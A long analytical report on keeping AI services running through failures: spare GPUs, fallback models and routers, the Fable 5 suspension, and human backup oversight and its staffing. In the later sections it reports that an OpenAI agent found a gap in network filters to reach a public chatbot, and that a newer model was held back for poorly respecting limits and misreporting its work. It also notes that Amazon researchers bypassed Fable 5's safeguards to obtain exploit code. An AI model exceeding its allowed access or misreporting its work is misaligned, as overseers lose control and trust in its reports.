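Even a well-maintained reserve cluster has some broken machines. In a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar's team counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them from hardware. The rate was higher in Meta's 2024 training of Llama 3, where hardware failed every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs, or 4.3 times per 1,000 servers per day, assuming eight GPUs per server.

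The same team gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Scaling up the smaller job's rate, again with eight GPUs per server, would give one every 50 minutes, so planners shouldn't assume that failures grow only in proportion to job size. Each restart of the whole run took up to ten minutes, which left 44% of the time for training. Restarting just the affected replica cut the stall to three minutes and raised training time to 80%.

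Other operators report similar failure rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, where many faults needed repair by the vendor. Meta's hardware interruptions come to about 5% of servers a month. But many failures don't require a spare. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs.

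Operators differ widely in how many spares they keep. AIReSim's example is 16 warm standbys for a job on 4,096 servers, or 0.4%. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster that ran jobs on 60 servers and left three spare, or 5%. Reflection AI used 16 servers in each rack and kept two more as warm spares, or 12.5%. The spares did less urgent work until they were needed. This ratio is high, but a spare in another rack would be outside the fast links that connect the GPUs within a rack.

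*Story of Two GPUs* (2025) found in a simulation that a job on 800 GPUs would need an even larger reserve of 160 extra GPUs (20%) if recovery takes 40 minutes. With servers available 99.9% of the time, the job needed only 5% extra.

An operator can have fewer working spares than it has listed. In the 63-server cluster, problem machines often filled the three spare places. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) notes that machines which have failed before are more likely to fail again, even after repair. Its team excluded these machines before large runs and fixed recurring faults, and the daily hardware failure rate fell from 2% to 0.1%. If an operator keeps its best servers for daily work and fills the reserve with repaired ones, more of the reserve is likely to fail when it starts.

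An attack on a data centre can also destroy its spares. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026).

### Why an organisation can't count on buying capacity on the day

Large AI companies secure GPUs years ahead, and smaller customers compete for what remains. TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, an opinion article, reports that the GPU cloud company CoreWeave raised its prices and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three. It also repeats an account from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz of a start-up that had signed a contract for GPUs but was told at the last minute to wait another three months, because a bigger customer had offered the supplier three times the price. A signed contract may therefore fail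 as a reserve if the supplier can postpone delivery.

New compute can't be built quickly enough to help in an emergency. The American Security Project says electric power is the main limit on building data centres and estimates that 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026. An outage at a major provider would also send many customers looking for GPUs at the same time. If a provider with a fifth of the market's capacity failed, the others would need 25% more capacity than they normally use to take over all of its work.

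Google Cloud's Dynamic Workload Scheduler helps when compute is scarce, but mainly for work that customers can plan. In calendar mode, a customer reserves machines for a fixed period, such as a product launch, while in flex-start mode, a job waits in a queue until machines become free (Tarre, 2026, *Google Cloud urges fallback planning for AI workloads*).

Neither mode guarantees capacity at an unpredictable time. Calendar mode suits a planned test of the reserve, and flex-start suits training jobs that an emergency has displaced. Google Cloud also advises customers to list acceptable substitutes for their preferred machine type and zone, so software can try each in turn. The list improves the odds of getting a machine, but the customer still gets nothing if every machine on it is taken. A substitute with a different GPU may need newly compiled code, which lengthens the cold start.

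### How much of the paid-for capacity is idle

The TechRadar article also claims that much of this scarce capacity sits idle. It cites an analysis of around 23,000 cloud clusters that found average GPU utilisation of 5%, and concludes that organisations pay for about twenty times the capacity they use. The author works for io.net, which sells access to pooled GPUs and would gain if companies shared their unused ones.

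Other measurements also found many idle GPUs, though mostly at less extreme levels. *The National Research Platform* (2025) reports average utilisation of 21% on a scientific network with more than 1,400 GPUs, rising to 31% after the operators introduced reservations for one type of GPU. Shi's team calculated that Ant Group could lend out at most 38% of the time on 1,100 GPUs, but had chosen services with little traffic. *Harvest* (2026) cites GPU memory use of 42% at ByteDance, and a different cluster where half the GPUs used more than 75% of their memory. Memory use is a poor measure of idleness because a loaded model occupies memory even when nobody sends a request.

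Low average use does not prove waste either. In the public request records that Kabakibo's team examined, peak demand was two to twenty times the average. If a service with a twentyfold peak bought exactly enough GPUs for its busiest moment, they would be 5% busy on average.

Idle GPUs are useful in an emergency only if they stay free long enough and can change jobs fast enough. At Ant Group, the median idle period was 62 seconds, but 59% of the idle GPU time fell in periods longer than an hour. If waking a sleeping model took four minutes instead of a few seconds, the share of GPU time the company could lend would drop below 8%. The 38% is also an average over a week, and an emergency may come at the busiest hour, when fewer GPUs are idle. An organisation that treats idle GPUs as a reserve should therefore count only those that are free at its busiest hour.

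## Fallback models

Spare compute is useful only if an organisation has a model to run on it. Its fallback can be an earlier model from the same developer, a rival developer's model, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) run on its own machines, a small model, or a set of fixed rules. The organisation can also plan for people to do the work without a model.

### From an earlier version to no model at all

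| Fallback | Works when | Fails when | Capability lost | Cost of keeping it ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, same developer | The newest model is faulty or withdrawn | The developer's whole service stops or becomes off limits | Often little on short tasks, more on long ones | Occasional tests |
| Rival's model | One developer's service stops, or a government bars its products | Both developers depend on the same failed cloud, or one order covers both | Depends on the task, sometimes none | A second contract, with its own prompts and tests |
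| Open-weight model on own machines | Outside services stop or contracts end | The organisation's own site fails, or the weights are suspect | The gap between open-weight and closed models | Many chips, or only storage if the reserve is cold |
| Small model or fixed rules | Chips are scarce too | Requests go beyond a narrow set of tasks | Most open-ended work | One chip or an ordinary server, and regular updates |
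| No model | No AI is available | There are too few trained staff | Speed and volume | Wages and training |

An earlier version of the main model is the easiest fallback to keep, because it uses the same account, the same API and much the same prompts. It may also be nearly as good. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored four points higher than the older Opus 4.8, the next-best model, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

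But an earlier version is no help when users are barred from all of the developer's models. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that the Defense Department and its partners could no longer use any Anthropic product. A contractor whose fallback for one Claude model was another Claude model would have lost both.

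A rival provider's model covers that case, although the two models may make similar errors. A firm can keep the rival's model ready by sending it, say, 2% of daily requests. This tests the login, prompts and answer format every day, and it adds little cost because the main provider's bill falls by about as much as the rival charges.

Small models are cheap enough to leave running. One with 14 billion 8-bit parameters takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a single H100, which costs about $39,000 a year at $4.50 an hour. It can sort messages and answer common questions. Fixed rules need no AI chips, but they go out of date. A payments firm that keeps its old rules engine as a fallback has to update it for new kinds of fraud, even though the engine is idle on normal days.

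If people take over, the firm needs enough of them to handle the workload. A chatbot that handles 600 conversations an hour, each of which would take a person six minutes, does the work of 60 people. If fixed rules can settle half the conversations, 30 people are enough.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), on 12 June the company received a US export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect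 immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The last reply came at 9:58 p.m. and the first failure at 9:59, more than four and a half hours after the directive arrived. Willison was quoting Anthropic's statement at 9:01 and could still use the model, so a customer who saw the statement right away had about an hour to prepare.

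The API then returned a 404 ("not found") error with an instruction to use Opus 4.8. It did not forward requests to that model. A programmer who read the error could change the model name in a minute, but software running overnight would keep failing unless somebody had already written a rule for this case.

Anthropic says the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic says many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. In its view, such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

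The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's platforms on 1 July and to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds soon afterwards. The suspension had lasted more than 18 days, which alone would limit a service's availability for the year to about 95%.

Even so, most customers had an easy fallback. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few of them could have built much that depended on it, and they had used their Opus 4.8 prompts recently. Mythos 5's users could presumably return to its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover. They would have lost little capability, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. But Mythos Preview costs more than twice as much. The same order would be much harder to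 cope with for a firm that has relied on one model for a year and whose developer has retired the older versions.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig believes this was the first time the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the firm advises customers to check model names, aliases and fallback rules for anything that still points to a suspended model. An alias is a name, such as "latest", that a provider can redirect to a new model without the customer changing anything. A customer could therefore have been using Fable 5 without choosing it, or have listed it as the fallback for another model.

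Greenberg Traurig also warns that a company may need to review its customer commitments, data-handling restrictions and industry regulations before it moves work to a different model. That review could take longer than the technical switch, so it makes sense to do it when choosing the fallback.

Customers who moved back to Fable 5 in July got a slightly different service because Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. It also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints about restricted coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions, though complaints don't show how common the problem was. A firm that had tested its software on Fable 5 in June had good reason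 to test it again before failback.

### How a router moves requests

Customers can automate the switch with a router, software that sends each of an application's requests to one of several models. Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* describes one that the company built for Agentforce, its platform for AI agents. The router normally sends requests to OpenAI and keeps the same OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure cloud in reserve.

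The router first checks error codes. It can resend a request to Azure after a 401 (login rejected), 403 (permission refused) or 404 (not found), or after any code from 500 upwards (a fault on the provider's servers). If at least 40% of requests to OpenAI fail within 60 seconds, a "circuit breaker" sends all traffic straight to Azure. It resets after 20 minutes if OpenAI has recovered. The wait keeps the service from switching back and forth during a partial recovery.

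These thresholds suit a large service. A small firm that sends five requests a minute would reach 40% with two failures. If 1% of its requests fail on a normal day, two or more out of five will fail by chance in about one minute in a thousand, so the firm would switch needlessly about once every 17 hours. It could wait for a minimum number of failures, but would then take longer to notice a real outage.

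When a reply is slow, the router sends a second copy of the request and uses whichever answer arrives first. If one call in twenty is slow, and the two calls are slow independently, the user waits on only one request in 400. The method works less well when a whole provider slows down, because almost every request then goes out twice, and spare capacity sized for the usual 5% of extra calls would not be enough.

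The router must also resend enough of the conversation, because the new model has not received any of it. Salesforce monitors its failovers to decide how many earlier turns to pass on. If there are too few, the user has to repeat things, but too many make the request slower and more expensive.

Salesforce says this design gives Agentforce 99.99% availability, but does not publish the outage record behind the figure. The design protects against the failure of a host but not the loss of a model. On 12 June, a similar router set up for Fable 5 would have detected the 404 error, tried the same model on another cloud and failed again. To keep working, it would also have needed a different model on its list. Salesforce planned to add models from Anthropic and Google.

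### What breaks when the model changes

Each fallback model needs its own tested prompt, because developers refine a prompt by trying it on one model, and another may respond to it differently. For example, if a program expects the single word "approve" or "reject", a fallback model that adds a sentence of explanation can crash the program.

Agents also depend on tools, such as a database search or a payment system. A model calls a tool by writing a request in its provider's format, and formats differ between providers. When an agent switches to another provider's model, the router has to translate the list of tools and the record of earlier calls, and a mistake can stop the agent even if the new model works.

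A long conversation may not fit in the fallback model's context window, the largest amount of text it can take in at once, measured in word fragments called tokens. If a conversation has reached 300,000 tokens and the fallback accepts 200,000, the router must drop or summarise at least a third of it. Having the fallback reread conversations also costs money. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 300,000 tokens cost $3, so moving 10,000 such conversations to a model with the same price and a large enough window would cost $30,000.

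A fallback model may refuse a request that the main model would accept. Because the refusal arrives as an ordinary reply without an error code, the router will count it as a success unless it also checks what replies contain.

The most expensive mistakes are likely to come from half-finished agent tasks. If an agent's model fails after paying an invoice but before recording the payment, a fallback model given only the conversation may pay the invoice again. To prevent this, the agent's software should give every payment a unique number before sending it, so the payment system can reject a duplicate, and should keep its own log of completed actions for the fallback model to read.

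Small differences between models also add up over a long task. If the main model gets each step right 99% of the time and the fallback 97%, a 50-step task succeeds 61% of the time with the main model and 22% with the fallback. Switching to the fallback halfway through gives 36%. These rates are invented, but Anthropic similarly reports that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. In the company's own test on the card game Slay the Spire, Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often as Opus 4.8.

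The four-point gap on the index and the card game result both come from tests without an emergency switch between models. They measure how much weaker Opus 4.8 is, but not any damage from changing models partway through a task. A firm can measure that damage by saving a sample of half-finished tasks, having each model complete copies of them, and comparing the results.

### Falling back for safety

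Fable 5 also sends requests to Opus 4.8 when nothing has failed. If its classifiers detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one), Opus 4.8 answers it and the user receives a notice. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. Users working in biology and chemistry will see it far more often, because most requests in those fields go to Opus 4.8.

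A fallback model used for safety has to be too weak to do the dangerous part of the task, unlike one used for availability, which should be as capable as possible. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) says that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. This may be true of the most dangerous ones, but Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and demonstrate the exploit. If a user repeats Amazon's technique and the new classifier sends the request to Opus 4.8, the user may get much the same answer, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards prevent it. Anthropic considers that task routine defensive work, but if a task were both dangerous and within Opus 4.8's ability, the system would have to refuse it instead of rerouting it.

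Anthropic also reports that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on tests of offensive hacking. But in those tests Fable 5 blocked the requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, so the results don't show how far a user could get with Opus 4.8's answers.

The two kinds of fallback can interfere with each other. A customer's router might treat a safety block as a fault and resend the request to a rival's model that has weaker safeguards. To avoid this, the router needs separate rules for "unavailable" and "not allowed". The safety fallback can also break down. On 5 June 2026, four days before Fable 5's launch, Opus 4.8 was down for 111 minutes. If that happened now, no fallback model would be available for risky requests, and the system would need to fail closed by refusing them.

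### When a developer withdraws its own models

A developer's staff may also lose access to the company's best models, which they use in research. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run found a gap in the company's network filters and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped the run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as "inference [running a trained model] with tool-use (defined broadly)".

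Press coverage does not name any replacement for the paused models, but the terms of the pause left OpenAI's staff two fallbacks. The pause applied only to inference with tools on the most capable models, so staff could apparently still use weaker models with tools or the most capable models without them. An engineer using a model without tools can still ask it for advice or code but has to carry out every action personally.

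Customers seem to have kept their access. On 29 September, in the middle of the pause, OpenAI (2026) added a section to its safety documentation about "dots", always-on agents powered by its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which would have been strange if Astra had been out of service. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training and "internal inference" on 1 October, which also suggests that the paused use was internal.

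The 11 days are counted from the incident. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, says OpenAI decided to halt development hours after another disclosure on Friday 25 September, so the wider pause may have lasted only about six days. OpenAI publicly confirmed the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause was the company's second in three months, and OpenAI expects to need more.

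Future pauses could begin with little notice. When monitoring flags an agent's behaviour, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A research team that relies on such an agent should therefore have a fallback that can start within half an hour. If the fallback is powerful enough to need the same monitoring, the team will also need compute to monitor it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers.

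OpenAI also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was worse than the company had hoped at respecting limits and authorisations and at reporting its work accurately to users. Perfil's *OpenAI retrasa modelo Astra para reforzar salvaguardas de seguridad* notes that this was a different model from the one that reached the chatbot. When a model is held back before release, customers do not have to switch to another, because they have not yet built anything on it.

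### What a self-hosted model costs

An organisation that wants a capable fallback no developer can switch off has to run an open-weight model on machines it controls. It has to supply the chips and accept a less capable model than it could otherwise use.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the terabyte of weights in a trillion-parameter model needs 13 of them, or in practice two eight-chip servers. At $4.50 per chip-hour, keeping these on hot standby costs $72 an hour, or about $630,000 a year. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, $72 buys 1.44 million tokens. If a firm normally uses fewer than that in an hour, the standby costs more than the service it protects. A cold standby costs little more than storage for the weights, but in an emergency the firm has to find 16 chips and wait for the model to load.

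How much capability a firm loses by switching to a fallback model depends on the task. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that matched Fable 5 on the task in Amazon's report. A firm running Kimi K2.7 itself would have lost nothing on that task. But Anthropic cited the result to show that the task was easy, so it doesn't show how Kimi K2.7 would do on long or difficult work, where Fable 5's advantage should be larger.

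If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some number of months, a self-hosted fallback can do roughly what the best closed models could do that many months ago. A firm that automated its customer service two years ago could probably keep it going with a recent open-weight model. For an agent it adopted last month because only the newest closed model could do the job, it may have no self-hosted substitute yet and will need a rival's model or people. The firm should compare the models again on its own tasks whenever it changes its main model or a stronger open-weight model appears.

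## Backup oversight by people

When the software that monitors an AI system fails, backup overseers have to see what the AI is doing, judge whether it is acceptable, and stop or restrict it if it isn't. If the AI stays off, staff also have to run the service by hand.

| Task | Access and records | Authority | Training | If normal channels are down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See what the AI is doing | Live requests, answers and actions, with logs kept outside the failed monitor | Permission to read customers' data | Knowing what normal activity looks like | A second route to the logs |
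| Judge it | The AI's instructions, its permissions and the history of the case | Power to declare an incident | Practice on past failures, including subtle ones | A phone number for someone who knows the system |
| Stop or restrict it | Controls that cancel the AI's credentials, remove its tools or shut it down | The right to stop the service without asking first | Knowing which tasks a stop leaves half finished | A control that works without the usual company login |
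| Run the service by hand | Customer records, forms and payment systems | Power to approve what the AI used to approve | Recent practice without the AI | Printed instructions and contact lists |

Authority is the easiest of these to forget, because nobody notices on a normal day that it is missing. If an agent takes ten actions a minute and the overseer needs 40 minutes to reach the only manager who may stop it, the agent takes another 400 actions. A firm can avoid that delay by letting the overseer on duty stop the AI first and explain afterwards. It can also prepare smaller steps than a full stop, such as revoking an agent's payment credentials while letting it continue to answer customers' questions.

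### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes much of this a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions, education and the courts. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The stop button or its equivalent should halt the system in a safe state, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The European Commission's *Article 14* also mentions detecting and addressing "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

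Overseers must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, but awareness may not be enough. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled even doctors trained in AI.

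The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, the abilities Article 14 lists for overseers will not include doing the work without the AI. A lender could have overseers who can stop its credit model at any moment but nobody who can assess a loan application once it is stopped.

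### How many people it takes

A week has 168 hours. An employee with a 40-hour week who is away 15% of the time for holidays, illness and training covers 34 of those hours. Filling one seat around the clock therefore takes five people.

Suppose a monitor raises 300 alerts an hour and each takes a reviewer four minutes. That makes 1,200 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 20 reviewers fully busy. Staffing those 20 positions around the clock takes about 100 people.

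Monitoring software often sorts alerts and passes on only those that need a person. If this automated triage fails and reviewers receive ten times as many alerts, the firm needs 200 reviewers on duty at a time, or about 1,000 people for permanent cover. In an emergency lasting a few days, 400 people working 12-hour shifts could manage, but that is still four times the normal team.

Twenty reviewers can't in fact keep up with 300 alerts an hour, because alerts arrive unevenly. In a quiet minute some reviewers have nothing to do, and they can't use that time to work on alerts that arrive later. Call centres estimate the resulting delays with the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer who studied queues for telephone lines:

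C = [Aᴺ/N! × N/(N − A)] ÷ [Σ Aᵏ/k! + Aᴺ/N! × N/(N − A)], summed from k = 0 to k = N − 1

W = C × t/(N − A)

N is the number of reviewers, A is the number the work would keep fully busy (here 20), and t is the time a reviewer spends on each alert. C is the probability that an alert has to wait, and W is the average wait.

| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Alerts that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
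| 20 | 100% | Nearly all | Keeps growing |
| 21 | 95% | 76% | 3 minutes |
| 22 | 91% | 57% | 68 seconds |
| 23 | 87% | 42% | 33 seconds |
| 25 | 80% | 21% | 10 seconds |
| 30 | 67% | 2.5% | Under 1 second |

Delays grow sharply before full load because the formula divides by N − A, the number of reviewers beyond the 20 that the work keeps busy. Going from 25 reviewers to 21 cuts that number from five to one, which makes the average wait five times as long for alerts that have to wait. Alerts are also 3.6 times as likely to have to wait, so the average wait across all alerts becomes 18 times as long. With 21 reviewers, about 6% of alerts wait more than ten minutes.

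A team near its limit also copes badly with small, unexpected increases in alerts. For a team of 22, a 5% increase raises the average wait from 68 seconds to three minutes. With a 10% increase, the team never catches up.

Larger teams need proportionally fewer spare reviewers. At 3,000 alerts an hour, a team needs six reviewers beyond the 200, or 3% more, to keep the average wait under half a minute. The smaller team needs four beyond its 20, or 20% more, to do the same.

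Erlang C assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate. In an emergency, one fault can set off hundreds at once, so the real waits will be longer. The formula also leaves out the backlog that builds up before the overseers arrive. If they take an hour to start, 300 alerts are already waiting. A team of 22 can handle 330 an hour, only 30 more than come in, so it needs ten hours to clear the backlog, while a team of 30 needs two hours.

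Few firms could find 200 reviewers at short notice. Experts from a national pool might help, but they would first have to learn the firm's systems. Reducing the work is usually more realistic. If the firm cuts the AI's traffic by nine-tenths, the alerts fall back to about 300 an hour and the normal team can review them all.

### When a fallback exists only on paper

Shelby argues that a fallback "documented but not resourced is not a control". Human oversight counts as a fallback only if the firm staffs it and the staff can still work without the AI, and do so often enough to keep their skills. If the firm has closed down the old manual process or let it decay, Shelby calls the fallback fictional. The firm then depends completely on the AI, even if its risk register lists a fallback.

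Gradual staff cuts can leave a fallback unable to do its job, even if nobody decides to abandon it. While Shelby's customer-service chatbot works well, the contact centre that backs it up looks like a place to save money. Suppose the centre starts with the 60 people it needs to take over the chatbot's work and loses five a year to cost cuts. After three years, it could handle only three-quarters of the load. Under the Erlang C queueing model, its queue would then grow for as long as the chatbot was down, even though the recovery plan still listed the centre as the fallback.

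Shelby supports this with illustrative cases rather than data, and does not say how often staff must practise. The staffing requirement is easy to check with the sums above. A firm that plans to have 22 reviewers on duty around the clock but has only 60 trained people can fill about 12 of those seats. Competence is harder to check, because it can fade while the number of staff stays the same.

### How fast skill fades when the AI does the work

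The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. From then on, examinations were randomly assigned by date to be done with or without the tool. The researchers looked only at examinations done without it, 795 from the three months before the tool was introduced and 648 from the three months after.

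The share of these examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were comparable, the doctors were missing about one in five of the patients they would previously have identified. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

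The two groups of patients were not quite comparable, since fewer of the later patients were women and more had sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but Zhou thinks some bias probably remains. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which could matter because the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the extra workload may explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

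A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI and then stopped. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% and then fell to 36.3%, but they had also gained more than a year's practice during the trial. Six of the 13 got worse between the first phase and the last, five improved and two stayed about the same.

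The results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations but the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Even a temporary loss is a problem for a backup team, which has to take over the day the AI fails, having used it until then. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a modest lasting loss, since its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

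Airline pilots have long worked with automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with parts of the automation removed. The pilots could still scan instruments and handle the controls fairly well, though only two ever practised with all the automatic aids off. They did much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and climb away from the runway with no significant error.

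The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, and then made instruments fail. The pilots almost always remarked that something was wrong, but many did not follow it up. When an altimeter gave false readings, 11 of the 16 pilots checked it against the others, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 flew on until the stall warning activated.

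These results are discouraging for AI oversight, because overseeing an AI is more like diagnosing a fault than handling the controls. Pilots who reported practising with puzzling instrument readings did no better in the failure tests. Casner and colleagues think their training may have covered only a few familiar failures. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors and had more trouble with the failed airspeed readings. Casner told Inside Science that the problem gets worse as automation becomes more capable, because the pilot is further removed from the work.

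The study had 16 pilots and didn't test them before they used automation, so it can't show how much skill each had lost. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights, flew it less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. Handling skills therefore fade too, although the decline seldom led to a serious error in the smaller study.

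None of this research tested people who oversee AI agents or language models. The doctors and pilots had learned to work without automation before they began to rely on it. Someone newly hired to supervise an AI agent may never have done the agent's job, and so may have no skill to recover. An overseer's work may also be easier to learn than flying, especially if it consists of checking short answers against a rule. Sánchez concludes that the medical studies can't establish how large the harm from relying on AI is or how long it lasts.

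The evidence is still strong enough to justify precautions that take little staff time. One shift a month without the AI takes about 5% of a full-time employee's hours, and would also show how much slower the manual service is. Such shifts can preserve human skill, but they can't make people as good as the AI. In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors working without GPT-4 scored 74% on diagnostic cases, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

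### Whether contract penalties can keep a fallback real

A client can check that a provider has named and trained its overseers, but can't easily tell whether they could take over from the AI. Bauer models whether a contract penalty could show this. In the model, a provider sells AI-produced work, promises that its people will step in when the AI fails, and agrees to pay a penalty if the work fails anyway. A provider that only claims to have capable people expects to pay more often than one that has them. If the penalty is large enough, only providers with capable people will offer it, so clients can identify them.

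How large it must be depends on how many failures the client can prove. Bauer measures the penalty as a multiple of the client's actual loss. The smallest multiple that works is:

m = 1/(θ(1 − s))

Here θ is the share of failures the client could prove with an independent checking tool. If the tool runs on the same underlying model as the AI it checks, it will overlook some of the same errors, so θ is reduced by a fraction s. With θ at 85%, the penalty must be at least 1.18 times the loss if s is zero, and at least 1.68 times if s is 30%.

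English courts enforce a contractual penalty above the actual loss unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the client. Keeping a human fallback could be such an interest, but Bauer sees a circular problem. Providers will keep real fallbacks only if penalties are large enough to make this worthwhile, and penalties will be that large only if courts enforce them. But courts will find no legitimate interest to protect if they see no real fallbacks in the market.

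The model follows the multiple that parties expect courts to enforce:

next m = 1 + λF(m)

F(m) is the share of cases in which a multiple of m would be large enough to work, and λ is the extra multiple that courts allow when they recognise the interest. Bauer sets λ at 3 for England. If everyone expects a multiple of 2, it is large enough in about 46% of cases, so the average multiple enforced is 1 + 3 × 0.46, or 2.38. Expectations then rise, more cases qualify, and the multiple increases to 4. The tipping point is an expected multiple of 1.77. If everyone expects 1.5, hardly any cases qualify and the multiple falls to 1. Clients then recover only their loss and cannot use a penalty to tell whether a fallback is real.

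A loss of insurance could push the market below that point, because a penalty is worthless if the provider can't pay it. In Bauer's example, insurers exclude generative AI and providers can afford only 1.5 times the loss. An exclusion of one period does no lasting damage, but under a longer one the expected multiple drops below 1.77 in the third period and then keeps falling to 1, even if insurers restore cover.

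The result rests on three assumptions. First, courts either enforce the full multiple of the loss set in the contract, which providers make as high as the law could allow, or award only the loss. Second, they recognise the client's interest in a human fallback only where the multiple the market expects would be large enough to work. Third, cases differ in how easily clients can prove a failure. The second assumption is the most doubtful, since a judge might ask only whether this client had good reason to want that fallback. Such a judge could enforce the penalty whatever the rest of the market expected, so the market's expectations would no longer be self-fulfilling.

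Bauer knows of no court that has recognised a human fallback as a legitimate interest, and the figure of 1.77 comes from chosen inputs, not from measured contracts. Bauer also runs a firm that advises on compliance. The model is useful mainly as a warning against relying on a penalty clause alone. A client can instead make the fallback part of what it buys, for example by paying a monthly fee for 22 staffed seats and withholding it when the seats are empty. Bauer accepts that such duties can replace the penalty, though the parties would have to draft them.

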